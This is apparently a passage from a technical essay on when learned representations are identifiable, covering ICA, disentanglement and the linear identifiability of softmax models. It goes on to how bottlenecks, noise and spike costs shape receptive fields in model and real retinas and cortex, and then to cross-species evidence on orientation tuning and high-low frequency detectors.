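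Two dictionaries can look very different and still produce the same code. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed 16-by-16 patches of natural images to half their size before sparse coding. The learned dictionary looked like noise, but correlating each unit's activity with the original patches recovered the familiar Gabor-like patterns. The shape of a unit's weights is therefore an unreliable guide to the feature it represents if its input has been scrambled.

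The theorem also covers only exactly sparse data without noise. It assumes that an algorithm has already found a sparse code that reproduces the data, and doesn't guarantee that training will find one. This matters in practice for sparse autoencoders, whose features can change from one run to the next.

### What independence leaves open

Real causes rarely combine as weighted sums. An object's position, shape and lighting all affect its image nonlinearly. If the mixture can be any invertible function, independence is not enough to identify the sources. Moran and Aragam credit this result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and trace the argument to an older construction by Darmois.

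As an example of the construction, suppose we replace each person's height with its percentile in the population, and their weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The second number has the same uniform distribution at every height, so it is independent of the first. Together the two numbers still determine height and weight exactly. But we could also start with the percentile of weight and add the percentile of height among people of the same weight, which gives a different pair of independent numbers from the same data. Starting from any weighted sum of height and weight gives another pair, so there are infinitely many such pairs.

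*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) applied a similar argument to networks that learn without labels. Many researchers had hoped that such networks would learn disentangled representations, in which each learned variable depends on only one true factor. The paper proves that for any set of two or more independent factors, another set has the same distribution, but each of its factors depends on every factor in the original set.

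The new set comes from converting each factor to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotating the Gaussians, and converting them back. Suppose two factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and have the values 0.841 and 0.5. The matching Gaussian values are 1 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.707 and 0.707, and converting back gives 0.76 and 0.76. If the first factor drops to 0.5 while the second stays the same, both new factors drop to 0.5. With the nonlinear conversion, non-Gaussian sources are as easy to rotate as Gaussian ones, so they lose the advantage they had in the linear case.

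Either set of factors can generate exactly the same images if the function that turns factors into images changes to compensate. A learner that has only the images can't distinguish the two sets, and a representation that is disentangled for one set is entangled for the other. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the learner can't distinguish them even with infinite data.

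The theorem applies to arbitrary generative processes, and the commentary notes that it does not account for the structure that real ones may have. A particular network may also favour the true factors over the rotated ones, but then its architecture or training contributes to the result, and the input distribution alone does not force it.

### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

Researchers have found many ways to rule out the unwanted solutions. Moran and Aragam divide these methods into restrictions on the function that turns factors into data and restrictions on the factors themselves.

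One restriction on the function requires anchor features, observed variables that each depend on a single factor. In gene data, an anchor would be a gene that takes part in only one biological process. With some further conditions, anchors determine each factor up to a possibly nonlinear rescaling of that factor.

Changes in the distribution of the factors over time can help determine the representation. Suppose two independent Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in one period, so that any rotation of them fits the data. In the next period, the first source has variance 4 and the second still has variance 1. Rotating by 45 degrees now gives two outputs with a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent, and the second period rules out a solution that the first allowed. Hyvärinen and Morioka used changes of this kind in 2016 to make nonlinear ICA identifiable. Other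 methods use a second observed variable, such as a label, that shifts the distribution of the factors. Animals see images in time order, but a shuffled collection of photographs doesn't contain that order, and labels come from outside the images.

Pairs of related views are another source of information. SimCLR trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. Reizinger and colleagues describe a proof that this training recovers the true factors if those factors are spread evenly over a sphere and the alterations change them equally in all directions. They consider the second condition unrealistic because heavy cropping does not change an image's factors equally in all directions.

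Nelson and colleagues instead require that the data-generating process roughly preserve distances, so that equal changes in the factors produce roughly equal changes in the image. A white square sliding across a black background satisfies this exactly, under a suitable measure of distance between images, because every small step turns the same number of pixels white on one side and black on the other. An autoencoder that reconstructs its inputs perfectly, and whose decoder also roughly preserves distances, then approximately recovers the factors up to a rotation. If the factors are also independent and non-Gaussian, ICA can remove that rotation.

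The researchers tested this recipe on four collections of images with known factors, scoring how far each learned variable reflected a single factor. Applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best of three specialised methods. This was a best-case comparison, because they used the known factors to choose each model's settings.

### Networks trained to predict

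For networks trained to predict labels or words, a different theorem applies. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models that give each possible output y the probability

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum covers all possible outputs y′. Here f(x) is the activity of the last hidden layer for input x, and g(y) is a list of weights for output y. Image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2, for which x is the preceding text and y is the next token (a word or part of a word). The theorem states that if two such models assign the same probabilities, and a diversity condition holds, then their representations are related by an invertible linear map.

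The proof compares two possible outputs, a and b. Dividing their probabilities cancels the sum, so

log[p(a|x)/p(b|x)] = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. If the representation has M dimensions, M such comparisons give M linear equations. Together they are Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L are differences between the first model's output weights and the columns of L′ are the corresponding differences for the second model. If both matrices are invertible, f(x) is a fixed linear map of f′(x).

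The diversity condition is that these M differences point in independent directions, which requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. With two labels and a two-dimensional representation, the probabilities fix only one number for each input, so the representation can vary at right angles to g(a) − g(b) without affecting the output. GPT-2 has enough outputs, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. A classifier with 1,000 classes can satisfy the condition only if its last hidden layer has at most 999 units.

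*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a simple example in which the predictions don't determine the representation. One can add any extra information to a representation, such as the background of a photograph, and set the output weights for it to zero. The predictions stay exactly the same. In the last hidden layer, the diversity condition excludes this case because the differences between output weights are all zero in the added dimension.

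Roeder and colleagues' proof does not depend on how the network computes f. The representations of a transformer and an older recurrent network with equally wide last layers would also match if their output probabilities were the same. But the theorem depends on the outputs as well as the inputs. Changing the labels changes the probabilities and can change the representation, as it did for Hermann and Lampinen's networks. In language modelling, the labels are the next words of the text, so the text distribution supplies both inputs and labels. The matching representations also need not correspond to the causes of the data.

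In experiments, Roeder and colleagues found that real networks move towards this limit. On small photographs, networks trained to match the bottom half of an image to its top half became more linearly similar to one another with more training, more data and more hidden units. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the last hidden layers, which are the only ones the theorem covers, were more similar than three earlier layers were.

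### Nearly equal outputs, different representations

Two real networks never assign exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations when closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of two models' probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the first.

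The representations can differ because KL divergence weights each label's difference in log probability by the label's probability. Suppose one model gives a picture a probability of 0.999 for cat, 0.0009 for dog and 0.0001 for ship, and another swaps the last two probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.002, but the log ratio of dog to ship is about 2.2 in the first model and −2.2 in the second. Roeder and colleagues' proof reconstructs the representation from these ratios, so a difference that hardly affects the predictions can rearrange the representation.

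Nielsen and colleagues turned this into a general construction. In the first model, the weight vectors g(y) all have length ρ and point in different directions. Each input's representation is closest in angle to the vector for its correct label. The second model permutes the vectors and moves each cluster of inputs with its label. Both models assign the highest probability to the correct labels, but clusters that are neighbours in one may be far apart in the other. As ρ grows, the probabilities of the wrong labels shrink towards zero and so does the KL divergence between the models, while the representations stay fixed. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which would be 1 for linearly related representations, never rose above 0.001.

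Two classifiers can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They repeatedly trained a ResNet-18 with a two-dimensional last layer. Two of the runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network, and between cars and horses in the other.

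This pair shows that networks with different representations can perform similarly. Their outputs were not nearly equal, however, since the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1. Networks also normally use far more than two dimensions. In a plane, ten clusters arranged around a centre can have only two neighbours each, so some similar classes may have to be separated.

Nielsen and colleagues also constructed a distance between output distributions that does guarantee similar representations. It works with log probabilities, so unlikely outputs count too. For each label y, its main term is the standard deviation, over all inputs, of

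log p(y|x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y|x)/ψ′(y),

where ψ(y) is the standard deviation of the log ratio between y and a fixed reference label in the first model, and ψ′(y) is the same for the second. The distance takes the largest such value over the labels, along with similar terms for the reference label and for inputs and labels exchanged. If the distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 0 means that they match up to the linear maps the theorem allows.

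The guarantee is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.0007 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. Ordinary training doesn't minimise this distance directly, although in a small artificial task wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations. Linear identifiability thus fixes the representation at the exact optimum, but guarantees little about networks near it unless something else makes them agree on improbable outputs.

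### Layers before the last

Most features that researchers compare between networks and brains are in earlier layers, where Roeder and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to these layers by restricting the rest of the network. Let f be the part of a network up to some layer and g the part after it. If two trained networks compute the same outputs, then g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)). If g′ is invertible on those outputs, then f′(x) = g′⁻¹(g(f(x))), so a single function turns the first network's representation into the second's.

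This function could still be very irregular. Nelson and colleagues therefore assume that g and g′ are smooth and change the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. The combined function then changes distances by at most (1 + L)². A theorem from geometry shows that a function that nearly preserves distances lies close to a rigid motion, meaning a rotation, reflection or shift. The two representations therefore match up to a rigid motion, with an error of at most

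c√(2L + L²)·Δ,

where Δ is the diameter of the region that the representation covers and c depends on its number of dimensions. The region must also be convex, meaning that it has no holes or dents.

In three dimensions, c is about 18.8. If the later layers stretch distances by just 1%, the bound is 2.7 times the diameter of the whole representation, so it guarantees nothing. The bound falls below one diameter only when L is under about 0.0014. This is a worst-case bound, though, and the trend it predicts appears in practice. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits and varied how far the decoder could distort distances. Pairs with less distortion had more similar representations, though they reconstructed the digits less well.

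They also measured agreement between independently trained copies of larger models. After alignment by the best rigid motion, the average mismatch was 15% of the diameter for a pair of Pythia language models and about 11% for pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. ICA, applied to each model separately, removed between 38% and 59% of the mismatch that the best rigid motion could remove for the masked autoencoders, and 25% for Pythia. So the non-Gaussian structure that makes mixed sources identifiable can also help to fix the axes of a learned representation. The earlier theorem already covered the last hidden layer, which the researchers used for the language models, so only the masked autoencoder comparison tested the new result on large models.

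The assumption that the later layers, g, never map two different points to the same output is also more plausible for some networks than others. It means that g keeps everything the earlier layer represents. This is plausible for the decoder of an autoencoder, which must reproduce the input. It is less plausible for a classifier, which needs only the details that affect the label. If a classifier's later layers discard some of what an earlier layer represents, Sevetlidis's example applies again, and two networks with identical outputs can differ in that layer by whatever the later layers discard.

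## How limits on wiring and noise change what is learned from the same images

Identifiability theorems mostly compare learners from the same model class, but the retina and the primary visual cortex process the same scenes with very different resources. Most of these cortical cells have oriented receptive fields, while the retina's output neurons, the ganglion cells, typically have round centre-surround ones. The images alone therefore can't explain either shape. *A Theory of Retinal Population Coding* (Doi and Lewicki, 2006) points out that efficient coding models of natural images predict oriented fields, which match the cortex but not the retina.

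Bell and Sejnowski's centre-surround filters and their oriented filters both remove correlations, so removing correlations can't by itself explain why the retina has the first kind and the cortex the second. Some other difference between the two must explain it. One candidate is the limited number of fibres in the optic nerve, which must carry everything the eye sends to the brain.

### A narrow channel between eye and brain

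In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in a convolutional network with two parts. The model retina has two layers, the first with 32 channels and the second with between 1 and 32. A channel is one filter applied at every position, like a type of retinal cell found across the whole visual field. The model cortex has up to four more convolutional layers of 32 channels each, followed by two fully connected layers that output the object's class. The researchers trained both parts together to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, starting each design from ten random sets of initial weights.

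A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels, so each channel has 1,024 units. The model retina sends 32,768 numbers to the cortex when it has 32 channels, but only 1,024, or one per pixel, when it has one.

With 32 channels at the retinal output, most units there had oriented fields. With 4, 2 or 1 channels, they had centre-surround fields, and oriented fields appeared in the next layer. Lindsey and colleagues measured how strongly oriented each field was by presenting bars at every angle and dividing its response at the best angle by its response at right angles to that. A perfectly round field scores 1. In networks with one channel and two convolutional layers in the cortex, the average was 1.56 at the retinal output and 3.05 in the next layer. Fields made of random noise averaged 1.97, so the retinal fields were rounder than expected by chance.

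The images, task and training method were the same throughout, so the difference came from the width of the retinal output. In another version, a second narrow layer represented the relay station between eye and cortex. Centre-surround fields formed in both narrow layers, and oriented fields formed only where the network widened again. The oriented units drew mainly on centre-surround units lined up along their preferred edge, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for the cortex. The pattern broke down only when the model's cortex had no convolutional layers, in which case the retinal fields varied from run to run and were hard to interpret.

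Reducing the number of channels reduces both the number of neurons and the number of cell types. To separate the two, Lindsey and colleagues built a retina with as many output units as four channels provide, but let each unit have its own weights, so that each could be its own cell type. This network had too many weights to train from scratch, so they attached the new retina to a cortex already trained with 32 channels. Centre-surround fields still formed. The units also fell into two clusters resembling the ON and OFF cells of real retinas, which respond respectively to light and darkness in the centre of their fields. The centre-surround fields therefore depend on the number of neurons, not on a limit on cell types.

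### The error signal passes through the same channel

A narrow layer also affects how the layers before it learn. Backpropagation, the standard training method, sends the output error backwards through the network's own connections, so a bottleneck restricts the error signal as well as the visual signal. Hanut and Kadmon (2025), in *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, separated these effects by sending the error through its own feedback connections.

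They first kept every layer of a similar network at full width and restricted only the error signal, so that it could vary in just a few independent directions. The model retina developed centre-surround fields. They then restored the narrow retinal output but sent the model retina an unrestricted error signal from near the end of the network, and its fields became oriented. In these networks, the effect that Lindsey and colleagues found therefore depends on how the error signal reaches the model retina, and a narrow retinal output alone does not produce centre-surround fields.

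This weakens the case that the optic nerve explains the receptive fields of real retinas. Lindsey and colleagues used training to represent the effect of natural selection, which does not send errors back through the nerve. Hanut and Kadmon also note that there is no evidence of error signals travelling from the cortex or thalamus to the retina, and researchers believe retinal receptive fields develop through unsupervised learning. Neither experiment rules out a role for the optic nerve, but an explanation that does not rely on backpropagated errors would be more convincing.

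### Noise and the cost of spikes

Karklin and Simoncelli (2011), in *Efficient coding of natural images with a population of noisy Linear-Nonlinear neurons*, offer one. Their neurons have no object to recognise and only have to preserve information about the image. The response of a neuron is

r = f(w·(x + nₓ)) + nᵣ,

where x is an image patch, w is the neuron's filter, and f is a response curve that never decreases. The noise nₓ enters with the image, and nᵣ is added to the response. Learning adjusts the filters and the curves together to maximise

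I(X;R) − Σ λⱼ⟨rⱼ⟩.

Here I(X;R) is the mutual information, or how much the responses of all the neurons reveal about the image, ⟨rⱼ⟩ is the average firing of neuron j, and λⱼ is its penalty per spike. Karklin and Simoncelli set the penalties so that each neuron fired one spike per image on average.

They trained 100 such neurons on unwhitened 16-by-16 patches of outdoor photographs, with pixels of variance 1. When the input noise had a standard deviation of 0.4 and the output noise a standard deviation of 2, all the filters became centre-surround. Of the neurons, 41 were ON and 59 were OFF, and the ON neurons had larger fields. Recordings from primate retinas show the same imbalance. When they lowered both noise levels to 0.1, 100 neurons learned local, oriented filters from the same photographs. With as many neurons as pixels and almost no noise, the learning rule for the filters becomes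 that of ICA.

Noise changes the best filter in at least two ways. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has the same power at every spatial frequency, while the power of natural images falls as 1/f², so fine detail is lost first. A neuron that adds up neighbouring pixels averages out some of the noise and keeps the coarser structure. Noise also makes the distribution of filter outputs less heavy-tailed, which weakens the statistical signal that favours edge detectors. If a filter's output has an excess kurtosis of 10, adding independent Gaussian noise of the same variance lowers it to 10/4 = 2.5.

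Under noisy conditions, mismatched filters, such as those learned at low noise, conveyed about 10 bits less per image for the same number of spikes, or needed about 50% more spikes to convey the same information. Eichhorn and colleagues had found that oriented filters remove only 2 or 3% more redundancy than whitening alone. The two measures differ, but a filter's shape appears to matter much more when noise is present and spikes are penalized.

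Karklin and Simoncelli note that the cortex has to deal with noise and nonlinearity accumulated over the earlier stages, so they reject the idea that the retina is the noisy case and the cortex the noiseless one. The effect of noise may also depend on the objective. When Lindsey and colleagues added image noise and a penalty on retinal activity to their classification network without a bottleneck, the retinal receptive fields stayed oriented at every setting at which the network could still do its task.

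### Several cell types from the same movies

The retina uses several kinds of centre-surround cell. In primates, 68% of ganglion cells are either midget cells, which have small fields and respond slowly, or parasol cells, which have large fields and respond quickly. Both come in ON and OFF versions. *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding* (Ocko, Lindsey and colleagues, 2018) explains this division by the need to limit firing.

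Ocko and colleagues modeled cells that encode movies so that a linear decoder can reconstruct as much of the variance as possible. The penalty for each cell is proportional to ⟨Y²⟩^(p/2), where Y is its output and p determines how steeply the penalty rises. They proved that several cell types perform better than one only if p is less than 2.

An example with two photoreceptors shows why. Suppose their signals x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. With one cell type, each ganglion cell could copy one photoreceptor, and both outputs would have variance 1. With two types, one cell could compute (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and the other (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which have variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The second code is a rotation of the first, so if both cells have equal noise, the two codes allow equally good reconstruction. If p = 2, the penalty is the sum of the variances, which is 2 for both codes. If p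 = 1, the penalty is the sum of the square roots of the variances, which is 2 for one cell type and 1.34 + 0.45 = 1.79 for two. Ocko and colleagues chose p = 1 because the energy a neuron uses rises roughly in proportion to its firing rate.

In natural movies, power falls with both spatial frequency k and temporal frequency ω, approximately as 1/(k²ω²), so the strongest signals are either coarse and fast or fine and slow. The best pair of cell types divided these signals between them. One type had few cells with large fields and fast responses, like parasol cells, and the other had many cells with small fields and slow responses, like midget cells. The pair needed 33% less firing than the best single type to reach the same reconstruction error. A network whose firing rates could not go below zero also split each type into ON and OFF versions.

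Ocko and colleagues chose the firing budget to make 93% of the model's cells midget-like, as in part of the primate retina, so that figure is not a prediction. A better test is how the share of midget cells changes with cell density across the human retina. The model reproduced this closely with one fitted parameter, but it did not match the retinas of other species, such as mice.

### The size of the brain behind the eye

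Lindsey and colleagues have a possible explanation for the mismatch with mice. In their model, the retina learned different computations depending on the depth of the cortex. A retina with one output channel, followed by four convolutional layers, was almost linear, and a weighted sum of pixels explained 90% of the variance in its responses. With a shallower cortex, the retina's responses were less linear and a linear decoder could reconstruct less of the image from them, but they separated the object classes better. When the network after the retina is weak, some of the processing needed to recognise objects has to happen in the retina, whereas a strong network does better if the retina passes on the image.

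This predicts that small vertebrates should have retinas full of specialised feature detectors, and that primates should have mostly linear ones. As evidence, Lindsey and colleagues cited the most common ganglion cell in primates and in mice. In primates it is the midget cell, which is roughly linear and makes up about 50% of all ganglion cells and over 95% in the central retina. In mice it is the W3 cell, a nonlinear detector that probably warns of predators overhead, but it makes up only 13% of ganglion cells. Depending on the other 87%, the mouse retina as a whole could be mostly linear or mostly nonlinear. They also acknowledged that primate parasol cells are nonlinear.

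Later recordings give the prediction little support. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, showed marmoset and mouse retinas natural images that moved as they would with each animal's gaze. Both species had some nearly linear cells and some strongly nonlinear ones. The nearly linear cells were OFF midget cells in marmosets and sustained OFF alpha cells in mice, and these two types may have evolved from the same ancestral type. Even midget cells generally showed substantial rectification, meaning that inputs below a threshold had little effect. Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues (2026), in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina*, found two further nonlinear mechanisms in the primate outer retina that contribute significantly to responses to natural stimuli.

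These results do not refute the prediction, because it concerns the proportions of cell types and the recordings were incomplete. Karamanlis and colleagues identified four types in each species, and W3 cells were not among them. Their marmoset tissue came from the periphery of the retina, where midget cells are less dominant. A decisive test would record complete cell populations from several species responding to the same scenes.

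The recordings also fit poorly with efficient coding. Neighbouring ON parasol cells were nearly as correlated as the light reaching them, and more than 20% of the information in single parasol cells could be redundant. These cells were also the most reliable of the four types, so the redundancy probably did not serve to counteract noise. An earlier paper, *Decorrelation and efficient coding by retinal ganglion cells* (Pitkow and Meister, 2012), found that ganglion cells do reduce correlations, but mostly through nonlinear processing rather than through their centre-surround fields. A model can therefore predict the shape of these fields correctly even if the retina gains its efficiency in another way.

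Convolutional networks may be a better model of the retina than of the cortex. *Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy* (Dyballa, Rudzite and colleagues, 2024) compared how the retina and visual cortex of mice respond to the same moving patterns. The responses of 1,149 retinal ganglion cells fell into separate clusters, while those of 640 cortical neurons formed a continuum. Two popular convolutional networks resembled the retina in this respect. The oriented layer in Lindsey and colleagues' model may therefore have the right receptive fields without being organised like a cortex.

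### Colour through the same bottleneck

Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, trained 2,490 networks, most of them on colour images with Lindsey and colleagues' design, to test whether a narrow channel affects how a network handles colour as well as space. They called a unit colour opponent if some hues raised its response above its response to a black image and others lowered it below that level. They defined spatial opponency the same way, with striped patterns in place of hues, and the term covers both centre-surround and oriented fields.

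In networks trained on CIFAR-10, narrowing the retinal output to one channel raised the share of colour-opponent units there to nearly 100%, and almost all of these were also spatially opponent. Units in the next layer became mostly non-opponent. This difference between layers did not appear in networks with wide retinal outputs. Narrow, deep networks coded colour through simple comparisons of the image's red, green and blue channels, while wide, shallow ones had units tuned to particular hues such as orange-red.

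Other experiments kept the network design and changed the images. When Harris and colleagues randomly shuffled the three colour channels in each image, most colour opponency disappeared but spatial opponency remained. When they rotated all hues by 90 degrees, the units tuned to orange-red became tuned to green, 90 degrees away, so that tuning came from the images. Most other units were still tuned to the extremes of the red, green and blue channels, which reflect how computers store colour. Networks with random weights had no opponent units.

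The bottleneck had a weaker effect on other image sets. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the layers divided the work only partially, and only when the bottleneck was narrowest, but these networks were just 5 to 20% accurate and so had learned little. On street scenes and landscapes, where accuracy reached 80%, the division appeared only with a single channel. In *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), Harris and colleagues found that each layer added to the cortex moved the pattern one layer further on, so the pattern's position depends more on the distance to the network's output than on the distance from the image.

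### A menu and a budget

These experiments best fit the view that the data determine which features are good and resource limits determine which of those are learned. When the colours are shuffled, colour opponency is no longer a good feature, and little of it returns with any bottleneck. For natural photographs, both round and oriented fields are good features, and in Karklin and Simoncelli's model the noise level alone determines which of them 100 neurons learn. The failed attempt to reproduce the effect of noise and Hanut and Kadmon's experiment indicate that the objective and the route of the error signal also affect which features are learned.

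Natural images therefore do not force every efficient learner to develop oriented filters, though they may do so when noise is low and there are enough neurons. Locality depends less on the noise level. In Karklin and Simoncelli's model, each neuron's weights could cover the whole patch, but the learned filters were local at both high and low noise.

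## Evidence from other species and from altered early experience

Comparisons between species are harder to interpret than simulations, in which researchers can change the noise level or the number of units and leave everything else the same. Species differ in their eyes, brains and habits all at once. But animals are learners that no engineer designed, and many see similar scenes. If animals with very different brains develop the same feature, the scenes may be the reason.

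The main confound in comparing species is shared ancestry. Cats and monkeys, for example, may both have edge detectors because their common ancestor did. A feature shared by twenty mammal species may therefore count as a single observation, so distant lineages provide stronger evidence. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for more than 300 million years. Insects and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) separated from the vertebrates more than 500 million years ago, and their image-forming eyes evolved independently. An edge detector in an octopus brain would be hard to attribute to shared ancestry.

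Most detailed recordings of orientation tuning come from mammals, but some evidence comes from the retinas of other vertebrates. According to *Orientation-Selective Retinal Circuits in Vertebrates*, orientation selectivity seems to occur in almost all vertebrate retinas, so some cells respond most strongly to one angle before the signal leaves the eye. We can't tell from its presence alone whether different vertebrates evolved this feature separately or inherited it from an early ancestor.

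### Orientation tuning in four mammals

Cats, macaques, ferrets and mice all have orientation-tuned cells in V1, but the tuning differs in strength. Most V1 cells in cats and monkeys are selective for orientation, while more than half of those in mice are not, according to *Adaptation Shifts Preferred Orientation of Tuning Curve in the Mouse Visual Cortex*. *Visual Processing by Calretinin Expressing Inhibitory Neurons in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* reports selectivity on an index from 0, for a cell that responds equally to all angles, to 1, for a cell that responds to only one. The average was 0.18 in 65 inhibitory cells of one type and 0.25 in 173 other cells, only a quarter of which scored above 0.33.

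How closely the tuning of the two eyes matches also differs between species. A cell's preferred angles for the left and right eye lie within about 15 degrees of each other in cats and about 20 degrees in macaques. *Development and matching of binocular orientation preference in mouse V1* cites these figures and notes that in mice the match develops only after the eyes open.

Macaque cells are less selective for orientation than efficient coding models predict. *Sub-Optimality of the Early Visual System Explained Through Biologically Plausible Plasticity* compared the tuning bandwidth of 308 macaque cells with that of model units. A larger bandwidth means that a cell responds to a wider range of angles. The most common bandwidth was 19.1 degrees in the macaque cells, 9.1 degrees for ICA and 8.5 degrees for sparse coding. A third model, whose connections changed according to the relative timing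 of spikes, came closer, at 15.1 degrees. All three models learned oriented features from natural images, but ICA and sparse coding, which optimise a statistical objective, learned features about twice as sharply tuned as the macaque cells.

Similar tuning can also come from different circuits. In mice, neurons with the most similar receptive fields have the strongest connections with each other. In ferrets, a cell's selectivity depends on the combined weight of all its active inputs and cannot be predicted from the strong ones alone. *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute* suggests that one mechanism might explain both findings, because a simple stimulus activates whole groups of neighbouring cells in ferrets but not in mice.

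Orientation tuning in mice may not require learning. In *Emergent Orientation Selectivity from Random Networks in Mouse Visual Cortex*, Pattadkal, Mato and colleagues (2018) built a model in which random connections produce tuning that matches recordings. A random sample of inputs is almost never symmetrical, so it slightly favours some angle. The model predicted that a cell's preferred angle should shift with the coarseness of the grating, and the team found such shifts in mouse V1. A Gabor-like edge detector prefers the same angle at every coarseness, so these mouse cells may have little in common with the units that sparse coding learns beyond being orientation-tuned.

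Mice and monkeys also share similarities beyond orientation. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that many neurons in two macaque visual areas have an elevated baseline firing rate, which one visual feature raises and another lowers. Neurons in the mouse visual cortex do the same. Both species therefore use features in a similar way, but the features themselves can still differ.

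### The same feature in a different layout

A cell's preferred angle is a separate property from its position in the cortex. *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex* (Ibbotson and Jung, 2020) describes how cells with similar preferences sit together in columns in cats, ferrets and all primates, but are scattered in rodents and rabbits. In the species with columns, the preferred angle changes smoothly across most of the cortical surface, except at points called pinwheels, around which all the angles are arranged like spokes.

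Kaschube, Schnabel and colleagues (2010), in *Universality in the Evolution of Orientation Columns in the Visual Cortex*, compared these maps in ferrets, tree shrews and galagos (small primates). The three lineages separated more than 65 million years ago, yet their maps share a common design. One measure of this design is pinwheel density, the average number of pinwheels in a square whose side equals the spacing between columns with the same preference. According to *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture*, the layouts of the three species differ by at most a few percent, and later measurements in cats agree closely. The design most likely arose independently in carnivores and in the lineage that includes primates.

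Kaschube and colleagues explain the common design with models in which cortical networks organise themselves subject to certain symmetries. Distant lineages can therefore agree because of how the tissue develops, and not necessarily because of the images the animals see. The design's independent origins fit the forcing hypothesis, but they fit this developmental explanation too.

The models predict a pinwheel density close to π (about 3.14), and the cat's is 3.09. *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* found pinwheels in the tammar wallaby too, which suggests that such maps are not limited to placental mammals. The wallaby's density was lower, averaging 2.62 with a standard deviation of 0.40 across six measurements. The standard error is about 0.16 (0.40/√6), so the average is about three standard errors below π.

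Several explanations for rodents' scattered preferences involve resources. Weigand and Cuntz (2018), in *Optimal wiring imposes fixed cortical hypercolumn sizes*, estimate that each pinwheel takes about 30,000 neurons and that species with room for fewer than about 300 pinwheels have no pinwheel map. Together, these estimates imply a minimum of about 9 million neurons, far more than a mouse has in V1. Sohrab Najafian and colleagues attribute the variety of maps to how densely the inputs to the cortex sample visual space (summarised in SUNY Optometry's *How brains form visual maps*). With more inputs for each point in the scene, the cortex has room to sort them by eye, by light or dark, and by orientation.

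The contrast between scattered and orderly layouts is not absolute. In *Spatial clustering of tuning in mouse primary visual cortex*, Ringach, Mineault and colleagues (2016) found that nearby cells in mice have slightly more similar tuning than distant ones. They describe this clustering as a degraded version of the maps in other mammals and suggest that the two may share an origin. A shared origin would make the maps weaker evidence of convergence.

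It is also unclear what the maps are for. *On the dynamics of cortical development* cites an argument that they may have no function, since species without them have no apparent deficit in vision. Rodents have orientation-tuned cells but no orientation map, so the tuning does not require the map.

### High-low frequency detectors

Researchers already knew of edge detectors in animals when they found them in networks. A stricter test of universality is to find an unexpected feature in a network and then look for it in an animal. The best example so far is the high-low frequency detector, a unit that responds to fine detail on one side of its receptive field and coarse detail on the other.

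*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 such units in one layer of InceptionV1, about a third of the way through the network. The researchers identified them in three ways. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to activate a unit as strongly as possible. They looked for the training photographs that activated it most, such as one of a hummingbird's tiny head feathers against a blurred background. They also tested it on artificial patterns with a different spatial frequency on each side, varying the angle of the boundary and the ratio of the frequencies. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

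The weights show how the network builds these detectors. The units that contribute most from the previous layer form two groups, one responding to fine texture and the other to coarse texture, both largely regardless of angle. On one side of a detector's field, the first group excites it and the second inhibits it, and on the other side they do the reverse. In the next layer, 8 of the 20 units with the strongest connections from these detectors help find boundaries, mostly of objects.

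The researchers found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also found candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a different collection of photographs. All of these are convolutional networks trained on photographs, so we can't use their agreement to separate the effect of the images from that of the design. Camera lenses also often blur the background behind a sharp subject. A mouse raised in a cage did not learn from photographs, so finding the feature in its cortex would be stronger evidence than finding it in another of these networks.

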